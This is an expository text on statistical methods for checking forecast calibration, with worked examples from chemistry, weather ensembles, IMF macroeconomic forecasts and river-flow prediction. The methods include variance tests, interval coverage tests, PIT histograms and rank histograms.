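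With ten or twenty errors, the chi-squared test is the better choice if there is reason to expect roughly normal errors. With a few hundred errors and visibly heavy tails, the bootstrap is better. If one or two errors determine the variance, neither is reliable, and the analyst should report the result with and without them. Even without the worst error, the variance may be imprecise. Pernot removed one extreme error from a set of 102 calculated energies of small molecules. The variance of the rest was 1.04, but its standard error was 0.33, more than twice what normal errors would give.

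Even with normal errors, moderate over-confidence is hard to detect. If the right standard deviation were 25% larger than the stated one, a chi-squared test on ten forecasts would detect the difference only 29% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 60 forecasts. The mean standardised error is easier to work with. *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) reports that the usual t-intervals for the mean are satisfactory even for small samples of non-normal errors.

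### Plotting errors against the stated uncertainty

A forecaster who states different standard deviations for different forecasts also claims to know which ones are likely to have larger errors. Plotting each error against its stated standard deviation tests this claim. If the claim is right, the points form a fan that is centred on zero and opens to the right, with the scatter doubling wherever the stated standard deviation doubles. Pernot adds guide lines at one, two and three times the stated standard deviation above and below zero. If the errors are normally distributed, about 95% of the points at any stated standard deviation should lie between the two lines drawn at twice that value.

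If the errors are spread equally widely at every level of stated uncertainty, the stated differences in uncertainty don't help predict the size of the errors. If the spread grows with the stated uncertainty, but too quickly or too slowly, the forecaster ranked the risks correctly but misjudged their size.

Small errors should occur across the whole plot and large errors only on the right, because a forecast with a large stated uncertainty can still turn out almost exactly right. The correlation between the stated standard deviation and the absolute size of the error is therefore modest even for ideal forecasts, so a low correlation is not evidence of a fault. If the errors are normal, the correlation is about 0.3 when the stated standard deviations typically differ from their average by a quarter, and it can't exceed 0.8 however much they vary. Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship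 between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, made the same point about weather forecasts, adding that stated uncertainty is most informative on days when it is unusually large or small.

Another way to test the ranking is to discard the forecasts with the largest stated uncertainty, a few at a time, and recalculate the average absolute error of the rest. If the ranking is good, this average should fall steadily.

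Neither check works on the ten-forecast example, because all ten forecasts have the same stated standard deviation and the points would lie on one vertical line. In such cases, Pernot plots the standardised errors against the forecasts instead.

### Checking groups with similar uncertainty

An overall variance of 1 can hide two opposite faults. Suppose the errors of 80 forecasts always have a standard deviation of 3, but the forecaster imagines that some occasions are safe and others risky:

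| Stated standard deviation | Forecasts | True standard deviation | Variance of standardised errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 3 | 2.25 |
| 6 | 50 | 3 | 0.25 |
| All | 80 | 3 | 1.00 |

The forecaster is over-confident in the first group and under-confident in the second, but the overall variance is (30 × 2.25 + 50 × 0.25) / 80 = 1, the value expected when the stated uncertainties are correct.

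The binned variance check finds this fault. The analyst sorts the forecasts by stated standard deviation, divides them into equal-sized groups, and calculates the variance of the standardised errors in each group, with a confidence interval. Every group should have a variance near 1. If the variance declines from left to right, as in the table, the small stated uncertainties are too small and the large ones are too large.

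Pernot found this pattern in 257 heats of formation, the energy absorbed or released when a compound forms from its elements. The chemical model that predicted them also gave a standard deviation for each. The mean standardised error was −0.385, with a standard error of 0.072, so the predictions were too high on average. The overall variance was 1.28, with a bootstrap interval from 0.96 to 1.80, which is compatible with 1. But the variance was above 3 among the predictions with the smallest standard deviations and about 0.5 among those with the largest. The smallest standard deviations should have been at least 1.7 times as large, and the largest about 30% smaller.

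The pattern comes from how the model produces its uncertainties. Its designers scaled them all by a single factor, chosen to make the average stated variance match the variance of the errors in the data used to build the model, so individual uncertainties could still be wrong. When Pernot discarded the most uncertain predictions first, the average error of the rest did not fall. Pernot also corrected the predictions for a linear trend and gave them all the same standard deviation, about 0.13 kcal/mol, and found no clear fault in any part of the range. The model's own uncertainties had ranged from a quarter of that value to three times as much.

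The variance of standardised errors can also show differences that a count of hits would miss. Pernot examined two models of the uncertainty in 212 predicted reaction rates. Each model's 95% intervals contained all but one of the outcomes, so both models clearly overstated the uncertainty, but their equal counts gave no way to rank them. The variances were 0.37 and 0.60, so the stated standard deviations were about 1.6 and 1.3 times too large.

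The number of groups is a compromise, because large groups hide local faults and small ones give imprecise variances. *Can bin-wise scaling improve consistency and adaptivity of prediction uncertainty* (2023) suggests making the size of each group the square root of the number of forecasts, but only for data sets of at least 10,000. A set of 10,000 would give 100 groups of 100, and about five of them should fail a test at the 5% level by chance. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) sorted weather forecasts into three groups of about 122, all of which passed its calibration check, but warned that the check has limited power with groups of this size. If the errors are normal and the stated uncertainties are correct, the variance of 122 scaled errors falls between 0.76 and 1.27 about 95% of the time.

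Analysts can also group forecasts by other features, such as their size. In the ten-forecast example, the variance is 0.93 for the five lowest forecasts and 1.43 for the five highest, each measured around its own group's mean. The second variance is 1.5 times the first, but with groups of five the ratio would have to be 9.6 to be significant at the 5% level.

### Dividing first or averaging first

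Another way to calculate the overall ratio is to divide the average squared error by the average stated variance. This ratio should also be close to 1 if the forecasts are right. In the table of 80 forecasts, the average squared error is 9 and the average stated variance is 24, so the ratio is 0.38, which suggests that the stated uncertainty is too large. The two methods also disagree for the heats of formation, where this ratio is about 0.5 but the variance of the standardised errors was 1.28.

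The two methods differ because averaging first ignores which uncertainty belongs to which error, and lets a few very large stated uncertainties dominate the result. Pernot compared the methods on nine sets of machine-learning predictions in chemistry and materials science, and their results conflicted for five. In one set of 13,885 predictions, dividing first gave a mean squared standardised error of 0.97, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.01, but averaging first gave a root mean square error 26% larger than the square root of the average stated variance. Pernot prefers to divide first because that method is less sensitive to extreme uncertainties, but neither method is reliable when the standardised errors have heavy tails.

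### The spread of weather ensembles

Weather services estimate the uncertainty of a forecast from an ensemble, a set of model runs that start from slightly different conditions or use slightly different versions of the model. The forecast is the average of the runs, called members, and the stated uncertainty is their standard deviation, called the spread.

Meteorologists usually average first because the standard deviation of a few members is itself a rough estimate, and dividing by it inflates the standardised errors whenever it happens to be too small. For normal data, even a perfect ensemble of n members should give standardised errors with a variance of (n − 1) / (n − 3), which is 2 for five members. Grouping by spread is also misleading, because the group with the smallest spreads will contain many ensembles whose spread is small by chance. Pernot advises grouping by the forecast value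 instead when there are fewer than 30 members.

In a perfect ensemble, the outcome behaves like one more member. Suppose the members vary around their long-run average with variance σ². The outcome varies around the same average by σ², and the mean of n members misses that average by σ²/n. The two add up:

average squared error of the ensemble mean = (1 + 1/n) × average variance of the members

The members' variance here is the usual sample estimate, which divides by n − 1. In *Diagnosis of Ensemble Forecasting Systems*, Leutbecher advises including the correction when an ensemble has 20 members or fewer and notes that it hardly matters with 50. Dividing the right side by the left and taking the square root gives the spread–error ratio, and a ratio below 1 suggests over-confidence.

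Bias and measurement error can both make an ensemble's spread look too small. If 20 members have an average variance of 4, the squared error of their mean should average 4.2. Comparing the forecasts with thermometers whose own errors have a variance of 1 raises that average to 5.2, and the ratio of spread to error (the square root of 4.2/5.2) falls to 0.90 even though the ensemble is perfect. An average bias of one degree would have the same effect. Analysts should therefore subtract the measurement-error variance and the squared bias from the average squared error before judging the spread.

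This check has helped improve forecasts. Leutbecher describes a comparison of the Canadian, American and ECMWF ensembles in May and June 2002. All three had too much spread early in the ten-day forecast and too little later. ECMWF later revised its model so that differences between members grew faster, which let it reduce the initial differences by 30%. These changes brought spread and error much closer together.

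The ratios are now often close to 1. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports one-day ratios between 0.91 and 1.10 across weather variables for an AI ensemble. From the third day, the ratios for ECMWF's ensemble were within a few percent of 1 for every variable except temperature near the ground.

A ratio of 1 does not prove that an ensemble is reliable, even when there is no average bias. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, simulated an ensemble that exaggerates departures from normal weather. The actual weather had a variance of 1 over the whole period, while each member had a variance of 4. Spread and error still matched almost exactly, with both variances about 0.7. But when the ensemble predicted unusual weather, the outcome was usually among its least extreme members. Regressing outcomes on the ensemble mean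 would reveal the exaggeration, because these figures imply a slope of about 0.54 instead of 1.

A ratio below 1 can also suggest the wrong remedy. In another of their simulations, the members again had a variance of 4, their average spread variance was 0.4, and the mean squared error was 1.0. A forecaster who concluded that the ensemble had too little spread could add random noise to the members until the spread variance matched the mean squared error, but the forecast would be no more accurate. The apparent over-confidence came from a conditional bias, which is better corrected by halving every member's departure from normal. This reduces both the spread variance and the mean squared error to 0.1.

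Dirkson and Buehner found signs of the same problem in Canada's operational ensemble, which has 20 members. They examined five-day forecasts of temperature at roughly 800 metres over two summer months. In part of the southeastern United States, the ensemble's spread matched its error once the researchers had removed the average bias, but the forecasts varied too much from day to day. The ensemble still gave too high a probability to days in the warmest 5%.

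## Counting how often intervals contain the outcome

Standardised errors require a stated standard deviation, but many forecasters publish only a range. The simplest way to check these ranges, or intervals, is to count how often they contain the outcome. The share that do is called coverage, and it should be about 80% for 80% intervals.

In the ten-forecast example, the 80% intervals contain six of the ten outcomes and miss on forecasts 4, 6, 8 and 10. As with the average error, an analyst has to work out how often luck alone would produce such a shortfall from the expected eight.

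### Testing the coverage

If the 80% intervals are right and the outcomes are independent, each forecast has a 20% chance of a miss, and the number of misses follows a binomial distribution. Ten such forecasts would have four or more misses 12% of the time, so the shortfall is not significant at the 5% level.

Banks and their regulators often use a likelihood-ratio version of this test, which Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed for checking banks' estimates of their possible losses. It compares how probable the record of hits and misses is at the observed miss rate and at the stated one:

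LR = 2 × [misses × ln(observed miss rate / stated miss rate) + hits × ln(observed hit rate / stated hit rate)]

In the example:

LR = 2 × [4 × ln(0.4 / 0.2) + 6 × ln(0.6 / 0.8)] = 2.09

*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) explains that if the intervals are correct and the sample is large, the ratio approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. It therefore exceeds 3.84 in about 5% of samples. The ratio in the example is 2.09, well below 3.84.

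Ten forecasts are a small sample, however. The ratio exceeds 3.84 if there are no misses or at least five, which happens 14% of the time with ten well-calibrated 80% intervals. The exact binomial probability is safer for short series.

The likelihood ratio test is also two-sided, so it can reject for either too many misses or too few. An analyst who cares about only one of these faults can use a one-sided test. *Generalized Dynamic Factor Models and Volatilities* (2018) reports separate tests for too little and too much coverage alongside the two-sided test.

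Counting discards information, because an outcome just outside the interval counts the same as one far outside it. Suppose the right standard deviation is 25% larger than the stated one, so that 80% intervals contain only 69% of outcomes. A one-sided binomial test needs about 110 forecasts for an 80% chance of detecting this, while the chi-squared test on standardised errors needs about 60. However, a single extreme error can't dominate the binomial test, which also doesn't assume normal errors.

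### Misses below and above

An 80% interval normally leaves out 10% of the distribution at each end, so half the misses should fall below it and half above. *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (Allen, Burnello and Ziegel, 2025) includes this condition in its definition of a calibrated interval.

Counting misses above and below the interval separately distinguishes the sales forecasters Anna and Ben, who both had 60% coverage. Nearly all of Anna's misses are below the interval, because her forecasts are too high. Ben's intervals are correctly centred, so his misses are split evenly between the two sides.

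In all four misses in the ten-forecast example, the outcome fell below the interval, which suggests over-prediction. The lopsided split is weak evidence on its own, since four misses land on the same side by chance one time in eight. The number of low misses is stronger evidence, because ten well-calibrated intervals would have one on average and four or more only 1.3% of the time. The analyst could equally have picked out an excess of high misses, so that figure should be doubled to 2.6%, which is still significant at the 5% level.

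If every interval is shifted down by 1.5, the size of the average error, eight out of ten contain the outcome, with one miss on each side. But the analyst estimated the shift from the same ten errors that it then corrected, which makes the coverage look better than it would likely be on new forecasts. The result therefore doesn't establish that bias was the only fault.

A fairer version shifts each interval by the average of the other nine errors. Coverage then falls from eight out of ten to four, with three misses on each side. The drop is this large because four of the eight hits were only 0.06 inside the limits. Ten outcomes are too few to establish whether the intervals would be wide enough without the bias.

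### Why excess width is hard to prove

Intervals that are too wide have too few misses, but even correct intervals rarely miss at high nominal levels. The probability that n correct 95% intervals in a row all contain the outcome is 0.95 to the power n, which first drops below 5% when n is 59. An analyst therefore needs 59 hits in a row to reject the intervals as too wide in a one-sided test at the 5% level:

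| Nominal level | Hits in a row needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 80% | 14 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |

A forecaster who publishes one 95% interval a year could overstate uncertainty for 50 years without failing this test. The test can detect over-confidence much sooner, since two misses in the first seven intervals would be significant.

Intervals that are too wide are easier to detect at lower levels, such as 80% instead of 95%. If the stated standard deviation is 50% too large, 37 forecasts with 80% intervals give a better than 80% chance of detecting it, while the same chance with 95% intervals requires 59 forecasts. Without such a large sample, it would not have been clear that the 95% intervals for reaction rates, which contained 211 of 212 outcomes, were too wide.

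### Checking several levels

A forecaster who states a full distribution, or a centre and a standard deviation, implies an interval at every level. Plotting actual coverage against nominal coverage at each level gives a coverage curve, which should follow the diagonal.

A curve below the diagonal means that too few outcomes fall inside the intervals, and a curve above it means that too many do. A curve that crosses the diagonal suggests that the assumed distribution has the wrong shape. The table gives the long-run coverage for Anna, Ben and a third forecaster, who has the right centre and standard deviation but assumes normal errors when the true errors follow a heavy-tailed Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom. The last column gives the actual count for the ten-forecast example.

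| Nominal level | Anna: too high | Ben: too narrow | Heavy-tailed errors | Ten-forecast example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 34% | 58% | 40% |
| 80% | 60% | 60% | 84% | 60% |
| 95% | 83% | 80% | 95% | 70% |
| 99% | 94% | 91% | 98% | 100% |

With heavy-tailed errors, the 50% intervals are too wide and the 99% intervals too narrow, but the 95% intervals look almost perfect, so checking only the 95% level would miss both problems.

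Anna's and Ben's coverage curves are nearly the same, although one forecaster's intervals are centered in the wrong place and the other's are the wrong width. The coverage curve therefore can't replace separate counts of low and high misses.

In the ten-forecast example, the 95% intervals miss three times, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. Two of those three outcomes were only 0.08 outside the limits, so the misses may not be much stronger evidence than the four at the 80% level. An analyst who tests many levels and reports the worst one will raise too many false alarms. The levels do not provide independent evidence, because they all use the same outcomes. *Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management* (2017) describes a family of tests that includes Kupiec's and can combine several levels in a single test.

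### Faults that cancel over time

Intervals can have the right coverage overall and still be too wide in some periods and too narrow in others. Suppose a series alternates between long calm periods, when forecast errors have a standard deviation of 1, and equally long turbulent ones, when it is 3. A forecaster states the same 80% interval throughout, the forecast plus or minus 2.58. These intervals contain 99% of outcomes in calm periods and 61% in turbulent ones, which averages 80%.

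In *Evaluating interval forecasts*, Christoffersen (1998) objected that most of the literature assumed a constant error variance, even where this was clearly false, and tested only overall coverage. When the variance changes, a forecaster who ignores the change misses in clusters. Clusters are especially dangerous for a bank because several catastrophic losses in a row greatly increase the risk of bankruptcy (Malecka, 2021).

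Christoffersen's test for clusters checks whether a miss is more likely, or less likely, straight after another miss:

1. Mark each forecast as a hit or a miss, in date order.
2. Count the four possible transitions from one forecast to the next: hit to hit, hit to miss, miss to hit and miss to miss.
3. Calculate how probable the record is with separate miss rates after hits and after misses, and how probable it is with a single miss rate.
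4. Take twice the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, and compare it with 3.84.

For the forecaster who ignores turbulence, 200 transitions would typically look like this:

| | Next forecast hits | Next forecast misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a hit | 135 | 25 | 16% |
| After a miss | 25 | 15 | 38% |

The overall miss rate is 40 / 200, exactly the stated 20%, so Kupiec's ratio is zero. The ratio for clustering is 8.5, which is clear evidence that the misses are not independent. Adding the two ratios gives a joint test of coverage and independence, with a 5% limit of 5.99.

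The ten-forecast example has nine transitions: two from hit to hit, four from hit to miss, three from miss to hit and none from miss to miss. The ratio is 4.7, above the limit, but the misses alternate with hits instead of clustering. The limit is also unreliable for such a short series. Of the 210 ways to arrange four misses among ten forecasts, 27 give a ratio at least this large, so the exact p-value is 13%. *Testing interval forecasts* (Dumitrescu, Hurlin and Madkour, 2011) credits the economist Kenneth Wallis with making exact p-values available for these tests.

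Misses can cluster for reasons other than misjudged spread. A bias that appears halfway through a series concentrates the misses in the later part. Misses also tend to cluster when forecasts overlap in time, even if the intervals are ideal.

The test can also fail to detect patterns, because it compares only neighbouring forecasts. If a stock market is turbulent in the first hour of each day, hourly forecasts may miss at every opening without ever missing twice in a row. In *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data*, Clements and Taylor (2003) studied returns on FTSE 100 index futures within the trading day and concluded that Christoffersen's test is inappropriate when volatility follows a regular cycle. They considered a regression-based test and a modified version of Christoffersen's instead.

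Dumitrescu and colleagues divide the series into blocks and check whether the number of misses per block follows a binomial distribution. With blocks of 25 forecasts, the forecaster who ignores turbulence would usually have no misses in a calm block and about ten in a turbulent one, when correct intervals would average five in each. This method can detect dependence between non-adjacent forecasts. In their simulations, Christoffersen's joint test rejected correct intervals less often than intended when misses were rare and the sample was small. A year of about 250 daily forecasts with a 1% miss rate should have only two or three misses, and so few transitions to or from a miss to compare.

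*Evaluating Quantile-Bounded and Expectile-Bounded Interval Forecasts* (Taylor, 2021) describes how a forecaster could pass the tests of coverage, sides and clustering with useless intervals. For 80% intervals, the forecaster would give a range wide enough to contain any possible outcome on a random 80% of days. The range would lie above every possible outcome on another 10% of days, and below every possible outcome on the last 10%. Coverage would be 80%, and the misses would be split evenly between the two sides and occur at random.

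Taylor proposes testing whether the misses are related to the interval's limits. This exposes the trick, because anyone who sees one of these intervals can tell in advance whether it will miss. The interval score, which also depends on the width, would expose it too, but Taylor warns that a forecaster who cheats only occasionally might still have a competitive score.

### Three notions of interval calibration

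Calibration can be a stronger or weaker guarantee, depending on which forecasts the analyst groups together. Allen and colleagues distinguish three notions of calibration, which for 80% intervals are as follows.

Unconditional calibration requires 10% of outcomes to fall below the intervals and 10% above, averaged over all forecasts. Faults in different circumstances can cancel.

Auto-calibration requires the same shares among all the occasions on which the forecaster gave the same interval. Among all forecasts of "20 to 25", for example, the outcome should be below 20 in 10% of cases and above 25 in another 10%. A user can then trust each interval as stated. But forecasters seldom give exactly the same interval twice, so an analyst usually has only one outcome for each.

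Isotonic calibration is a compromise that an analyst can test. It uses the order of the intervals, with one interval ranked above another if both its limits are higher. Under mild conditions, it implies that each lower limit is the correct 10th percentile of the outcomes across all forecasts with that lower limit, and that each upper limit is likewise the correct 90th percentile. It does not guarantee the right coverage for each pair of limits.

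Auto-calibration implies isotonic calibration, which implies unconditional calibration. The first two are equivalent if the true percentiles never fall as the intervals move up.

To test isotonic calibration, Allen and colleagues use a version of isotonic regression that estimates a whole distribution instead of an average. It produces a corrected interval for each forecast, and the analyst measures how much the corrections improve the interval score. The method needs at least about 500 forecasts, and it works poorly when many intervals lie inside one another, because such intervals cannot be ordered.

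Their simulation includes an "unfocused" forecaster, whose distribution is an equal mixture of the ideal forecast and a copy shifted up or down at random by one standard deviation. In 1,000 trials, this forecaster's 90% intervals contained 89% of outcomes, compared with 88% for the ideal forecaster. The unfocused forecaster's intervals are unconditionally calibrated but do not meet either of the stronger definitions of calibration.

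The unfocused intervals fail because an unusually high interval is more likely to have been shifted up than down. The true average in the simulation varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1. When an unfocused interval is centred on 1.5, about 8% of outcomes fall below it and 2% above, instead of 5% on each side. Intervals centred on −1.5 have the opposite error, so the overall shares are still 5% on each side.

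Allen and colleagues also examined eight prediction methods on three real data sets, covering test scores, bicycle rentals and comments on Facebook posts. The methods' 90% intervals contained 87% to 91% of outcomes, but the corrections improved the score for every method, which suggests that none was isotonically calibrated. That evidence is weaker for the test scores, which had only 433 cases. The corrections also improve the score somewhat in any finite sample, and did so even for the ideal forecaster in the simulation.

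Auto-calibration is a demanding standard, but it uses only the information in the interval itself. If a forecaster always gives the same interval, all three notions are equivalent for continuous outcomes, and they hold as long as the correct shares of outcomes fall below and above the interval. Such an interval could still be far too wide in calm periods and too narrow in turbulent ones. An analyst has to group the forecasts by something else to detect this, such as recent volatility or whether the previous interval missed.

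### Intervals built from the IMF's past errors

The IMF publishes point forecasts of growth and inflation every spring and autumn. In *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies*, Becker, Krüger and Schienle (2025) compared two ways of using the IMF's errors over the previous 11 years to turn these forecasts into intervals.

One method sorts the 11 errors by absolute size, from smallest to largest, and sets the limits of the 80% interval at the forecast plus and minus the ninth error. The other keeps the signs, sorts the errors from most negative to most positive, and adds the second and the tenth to the forecast to get the limits. Intervals built this way can correct for a past bias, but they may be lopsided or even exclude the point forecast.

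The table gives the coverage of the 80% intervals for 2001 to 2012, pooled across the seven countries:

| Forecast | Growth, signs ignored | Growth, signs kept | Inflation, signs ignored | Inflation, signs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn, same year | 76% | 65% | 76% | 64% |
| Spring, same year | 76% | 67% | 75% | 65% |
| Autumn, next year | 73% | 70% | 67% | 54% |
| Spring, next year | 64% | 55% | 67% | 54% |

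Every figure is below 80%, and keeping the signs gave lower coverage in every case. Using only 11 past errors explains much of this. If the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the 12, its absolute size will be no larger than the ninth-smallest past absolute error with probability 9/12, or 75%. It will fall between the second and tenth signed errors, ordered from lowest to highest, with probability 8/12, or 67%. Most of the same-year results are close to these values. The next-year intervals for inflation fell further short, so the small sample was not the only problem there.

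An analyst can allow for the extra uncertainty. For instance, with 14 past errors, extending the interval by the twelfth-smallest absolute error gives it a probability of 12/15, or exactly 80%, of containing the outcome. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that build intervals from past errors, makes this kind of adjustment.

Keeping the signs of past errors can also correct for a bias that no longer exists. The IMF overestimated US inflation in most of the early years, so the signed method moved the later intervals down, and inflation then often exceeded the forecasts. Becker and colleagues chose to ignore the signs, partly for this reason. The two methods had similar interval scores.

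They made that choice using data up to 2012 and then tested the intervals on 2013 to 2023, so they didn't judge the method on the data used to select it. Overall coverage in the test period was close to the nominal levels. But in 2020 to 2023, during the pandemic and the inflation that followed, the 80% intervals contained 36% to 56% of growth outcomes and 24% to 64% of inflation outcomes, depending on when the IMF made the forecast.

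Coverage was near 80% over the whole period only because the intervals contained almost every outcome from 2013 to 2019. They were too wide for the calm years and too narrow for the turbulent ones. Becker and colleagues caution against judging forecasts on a period chosen for its extreme outcomes, because even good forecasts will look over-confident in such a period. The seven countries also went through the same shocks at the same time, so the many missed outcomes are not independent evidence that the method is faulty.

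## Where outcomes fall in the forecast distribution

A count of hits treats every outcome inside an interval alike, whether it landed in the middle or just inside a limit. An analyst with the full forecast distribution can record exactly where each outcome fell. The usual measure is the PIT value, short for probability integral transform:

PIT value = probability the forecast gave to a value at or below the outcome

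A PIT value of 0.5 means the outcome fell at the forecast's median. A value of 0.95 means the forecaster gave a 5% chance to a higher outcome.

Each forecast in the ten-forecast example is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. The first forecast was 10 and the outcome was 11, half a standard deviation above the centre. A normal distribution has 69% of its probability below that point, so the PIT value is 0.69. The sixth outcome was two standard deviations below the centre, which gives 0.02. The full set is:

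| Forecast | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIT value | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

On average, the ten outcomes fall at the 0.33 quantile of their forecast distributions. Correct forecasts would average 0.5 in the long run, and a lower average suggests over-prediction. The average for ten correct forecasts would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.09, so 0.33 has a p-value of about 6%. This is just short of significance, as is the result of the t-test on the same errors.

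### Why correct forecasts give uniform values

If a forecast is correct, the outcome has a 10% chance of landing at or below the forecast's 10th percentile, which means a PIT value of 0.1 or less. The same holds for every other percentile, so the PIT value has a uniform distribution, meaning it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

Because the argument holds for forecasts of any shape or width, an analyst can pool the PIT values of narrow forecasts and wide, skewed ones, and check whether they are uniformly distributed.

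PIT values show little about how far the worst outcomes were from the forecast. In the example, an error of −5 gives a PIT value of 0.006, and an error of −50 would give practically zero. The benefit is that a single extreme error can't dominate the result.

Quantities such as rainfall need an adjustment because a forecast may give a large probability to exactly zero. If the forecaster gives a 70% chance of no rain and the day is dry, the definition above yields 0.7 for the lowest possible outcome. *The Probability Integral Transform (PIT)*, a tutorial from the forecast-checking software library *scores*, simulates a perfect forecaster of a quantity that is often zero. Without an adjustment, about 19% of PIT values land in the top tenth, so the forecaster seems to under-predict badly. Spreading the PIT value for each dry day evenly between 0 and the stated probability of no rain removes the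 excess.

### The shape of the histogram

A PIT histogram divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal parts and shows the share of outcomes in each. If the forecasts are correct, the bars should be about the same height.

Anna and Ben, the sales forecasters with 60% coverage, produce very different histograms. Anna's forecasts are one standard deviation too high, while Ben's have the right centre but too small a standard deviation. The table adds Clara, who has the right centre but states a standard deviation 50% too large, and the ten-forecast example:

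| PIT value | Anna: too high | Ben: too narrow | Clara: too wide | Ten-forecast example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 56% | 29% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 21% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 12% | 13% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 7% | 14% | 25% | 20% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 3% | 29% | 10% | 10% |

Anna's histogram slopes down from left to right because her forecasts are too high. If they were too low, it would slope up. Ben's is U-shaped because too many outcomes fall in the tails of his distributions. Clara's has a hump in the middle because her distributions are too wide.

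The mean and variance of the PIT values can summarise these patterns. The mean should be 1/2 and the variance 1/12, or about 0.083. A larger variance usually means that the forecasts are too narrow, and a smaller one that they are too wide. The ten PIT values in the example have a variance of 0.105, but with so few values, chance could easily explain the difference from 0.083.

Real histograms often combine several faults. Podsztavek, Jordan and colleagues, in *Automatic Miscalibration Diagnosis*, note that an inexperienced user may find these mixtures impossible to interpret. They trained a small neural network to estimate from a histogram how the outcomes were actually distributed around the forecasts. In one test, the forecasting model had the square of the number it was predicting but not the sign, so the outcomes clustered around two values. The model forecast a normal distribution,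 which has only one peak, and the network correctly identified the two peaks as the problem. For two real data sets, the network indicated that the outcomes were skewed, and more flexible distributions improved the forecasts.

The network is based on the assumption that outcomes are always distributed around the forecast in the same way, so it would not reliably distinguish one forecast with the wrong shape from a mixture of forecasts with different biases.

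### A plot that needs no bars

How a histogram looks depends on how many bars it has. With five bars, the ten-forecast example shows an excess at the low end. With three, the counts are 6, 1 and 3, and the shape looks more like a lopsided U.

Laio and Tamea (2007), in *Verification tools for probabilistic forecasts of continuous hydrological variables*, avoid this choice with a probability plot. The analyst sorts the PIT values from lowest to highest, then plots each value on the horizontal axis and its rank divided by the number of forecasts on the vertical axis. For example, the height of the curve at 0.2 is the share of PIT values at or below 0.2. Correct forecasts give points close to the diagonal.

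The curve is steepest where the PIT values cluster, so each fault has its own shape:

- **Over-prediction:** the curve rises steeply at the left and stays above the diagonal.
- **Under-prediction:** the curve stays below the diagonal and rises steeply at the right.
- **Too narrow:** the curve is steep at both ends and flat in the middle. It is above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right.
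- **Too wide:** the curve is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. It is below the diagonal on the left and above it on the right.

If an analyst swaps the axes, above and below change places.

Kolmogorov bands show how far the curve might stray by chance. They are two lines parallel to the diagonal, at a vertical distance that depends on the number of forecasts, n. For a test at the 5% level:

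distance = 1.358 / √n

All ten points in the example lie above the diagonal, which is the pattern of over-prediction. The largest gap is 0.34, at the fifth-lowest PIT value. The curve stays inside the bands, which are 0.43 from the diagonal according to the formula (the exact figure for ten values is 0.41).

The bands are much better at detecting bias than a wrong spread. Anna's bias puts her long-run curve up to 0.38 from the diagonal, and the bands are that close to the diagonal after only 13 forecasts. Ben's over-confidence puts his curve at most 0.10 away, and the bands are that close only after about 190 forecasts. Counting how many outcomes fall inside his 80% intervals would have an 80% chance of detecting his over-confidence after about 35 forecasts. An analyst who mainly suspects over-confidence should therefore not rely on the bands alone.

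Podsztavek and colleagues point out that the histogram and the probability plot contain essentially the same information. Gneiting and colleagues consider the cumulative plot adequate when the sample is small and the faults are marked, but they find that a histogram with 10 or 20 bars makes small departures easier to see in large samples.

### A test on a river in flood

Laio and Tamea compared two methods of forecasting the hourly flow of the Tanaro, a river in north-west Italy, during a flood in November 2002. Each method forecast the flow one hour and six hours ahead.

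The first method used an ensemble of 100 predictions from the same type of model with different settings. The spread of the predictions reflected uncertainty about the settings but left out the random error that remains even with the right ones. The second method added this error to every prediction, using the model's past residuals after enlarging them to match the size of errors on new data.

Judging by the shape of its curve, the ensemble's forecasts were far too narrow. The fuller method's curves stayed inside the 5% bands at both horizons, though the six-hour curve lay slightly below the diagonal, a sign of mild under-prediction.

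Because the six-hour forecasts overlap, Laio and Tamea split them into six series, each containing every sixth forecast, and drew a separate curve for each. The test covered two weeks, or roughly 330 hours. The bands were about 0.07 from the diagonal for the one-hour forecasts and about 0.18 for each six-hour series, so the six-hour test was much easier to pass.

They also tested whether successive PIT values were independent, as they should be for correct one-step forecasts. The ensemble failed this test at six hours, while the fuller method passed at both horizons. But the test could detect only a tendency for high values to follow high ones and low values to follow low ones. At one hour, the fuller method's statistic was −3.17, and a two-sided test would have rejected independence, since high and low values seem to have alternated more than chance would explain.

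### Rank histograms for ensembles

An ensemble forecast gives a list of possible values, called members, instead of a smooth distribution. Meteorologists therefore sort the members and record the outcome's rank among them. With 20 members, there are 21 possible positions, from below every member to above every member. If the outcome behaves like one more member, each position is equally likely, and the outcome falls outside the ensemble's range 2 times in 21, or about 9.5% of the time.

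A rank histogram shows how often the outcome falls in each position among the sorted ensemble members. As with a PIT histogram, a slope usually indicates bias, a U shape too little spread, and a hump too much.

Errors in the observations can also produce a U-shaped histogram, because they push some recorded outcomes beyond the range of the ensemble members. An analyst can allow for this by adding random errors of the same size to the members before ranking them.

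Tests of whether a rank histogram is flat usually assume independent ranks, but weather forecasts for neighbouring days and places tend to have correlated errors. *Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence* (2018) adapts a standard test to allow for correlated ranks. The correction made little difference to the p-value in one of its cases, but according to the paper, this depends on the data.

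Flat histograms for separate quantities also do not guarantee good forecasts of how those quantities vary together. An ensemble might predict the temperature in each of two towns well but wrongly treat the two temperatures as unrelated. It would then overstate how much they can differ, so the rank histogram for their difference would have a hump.

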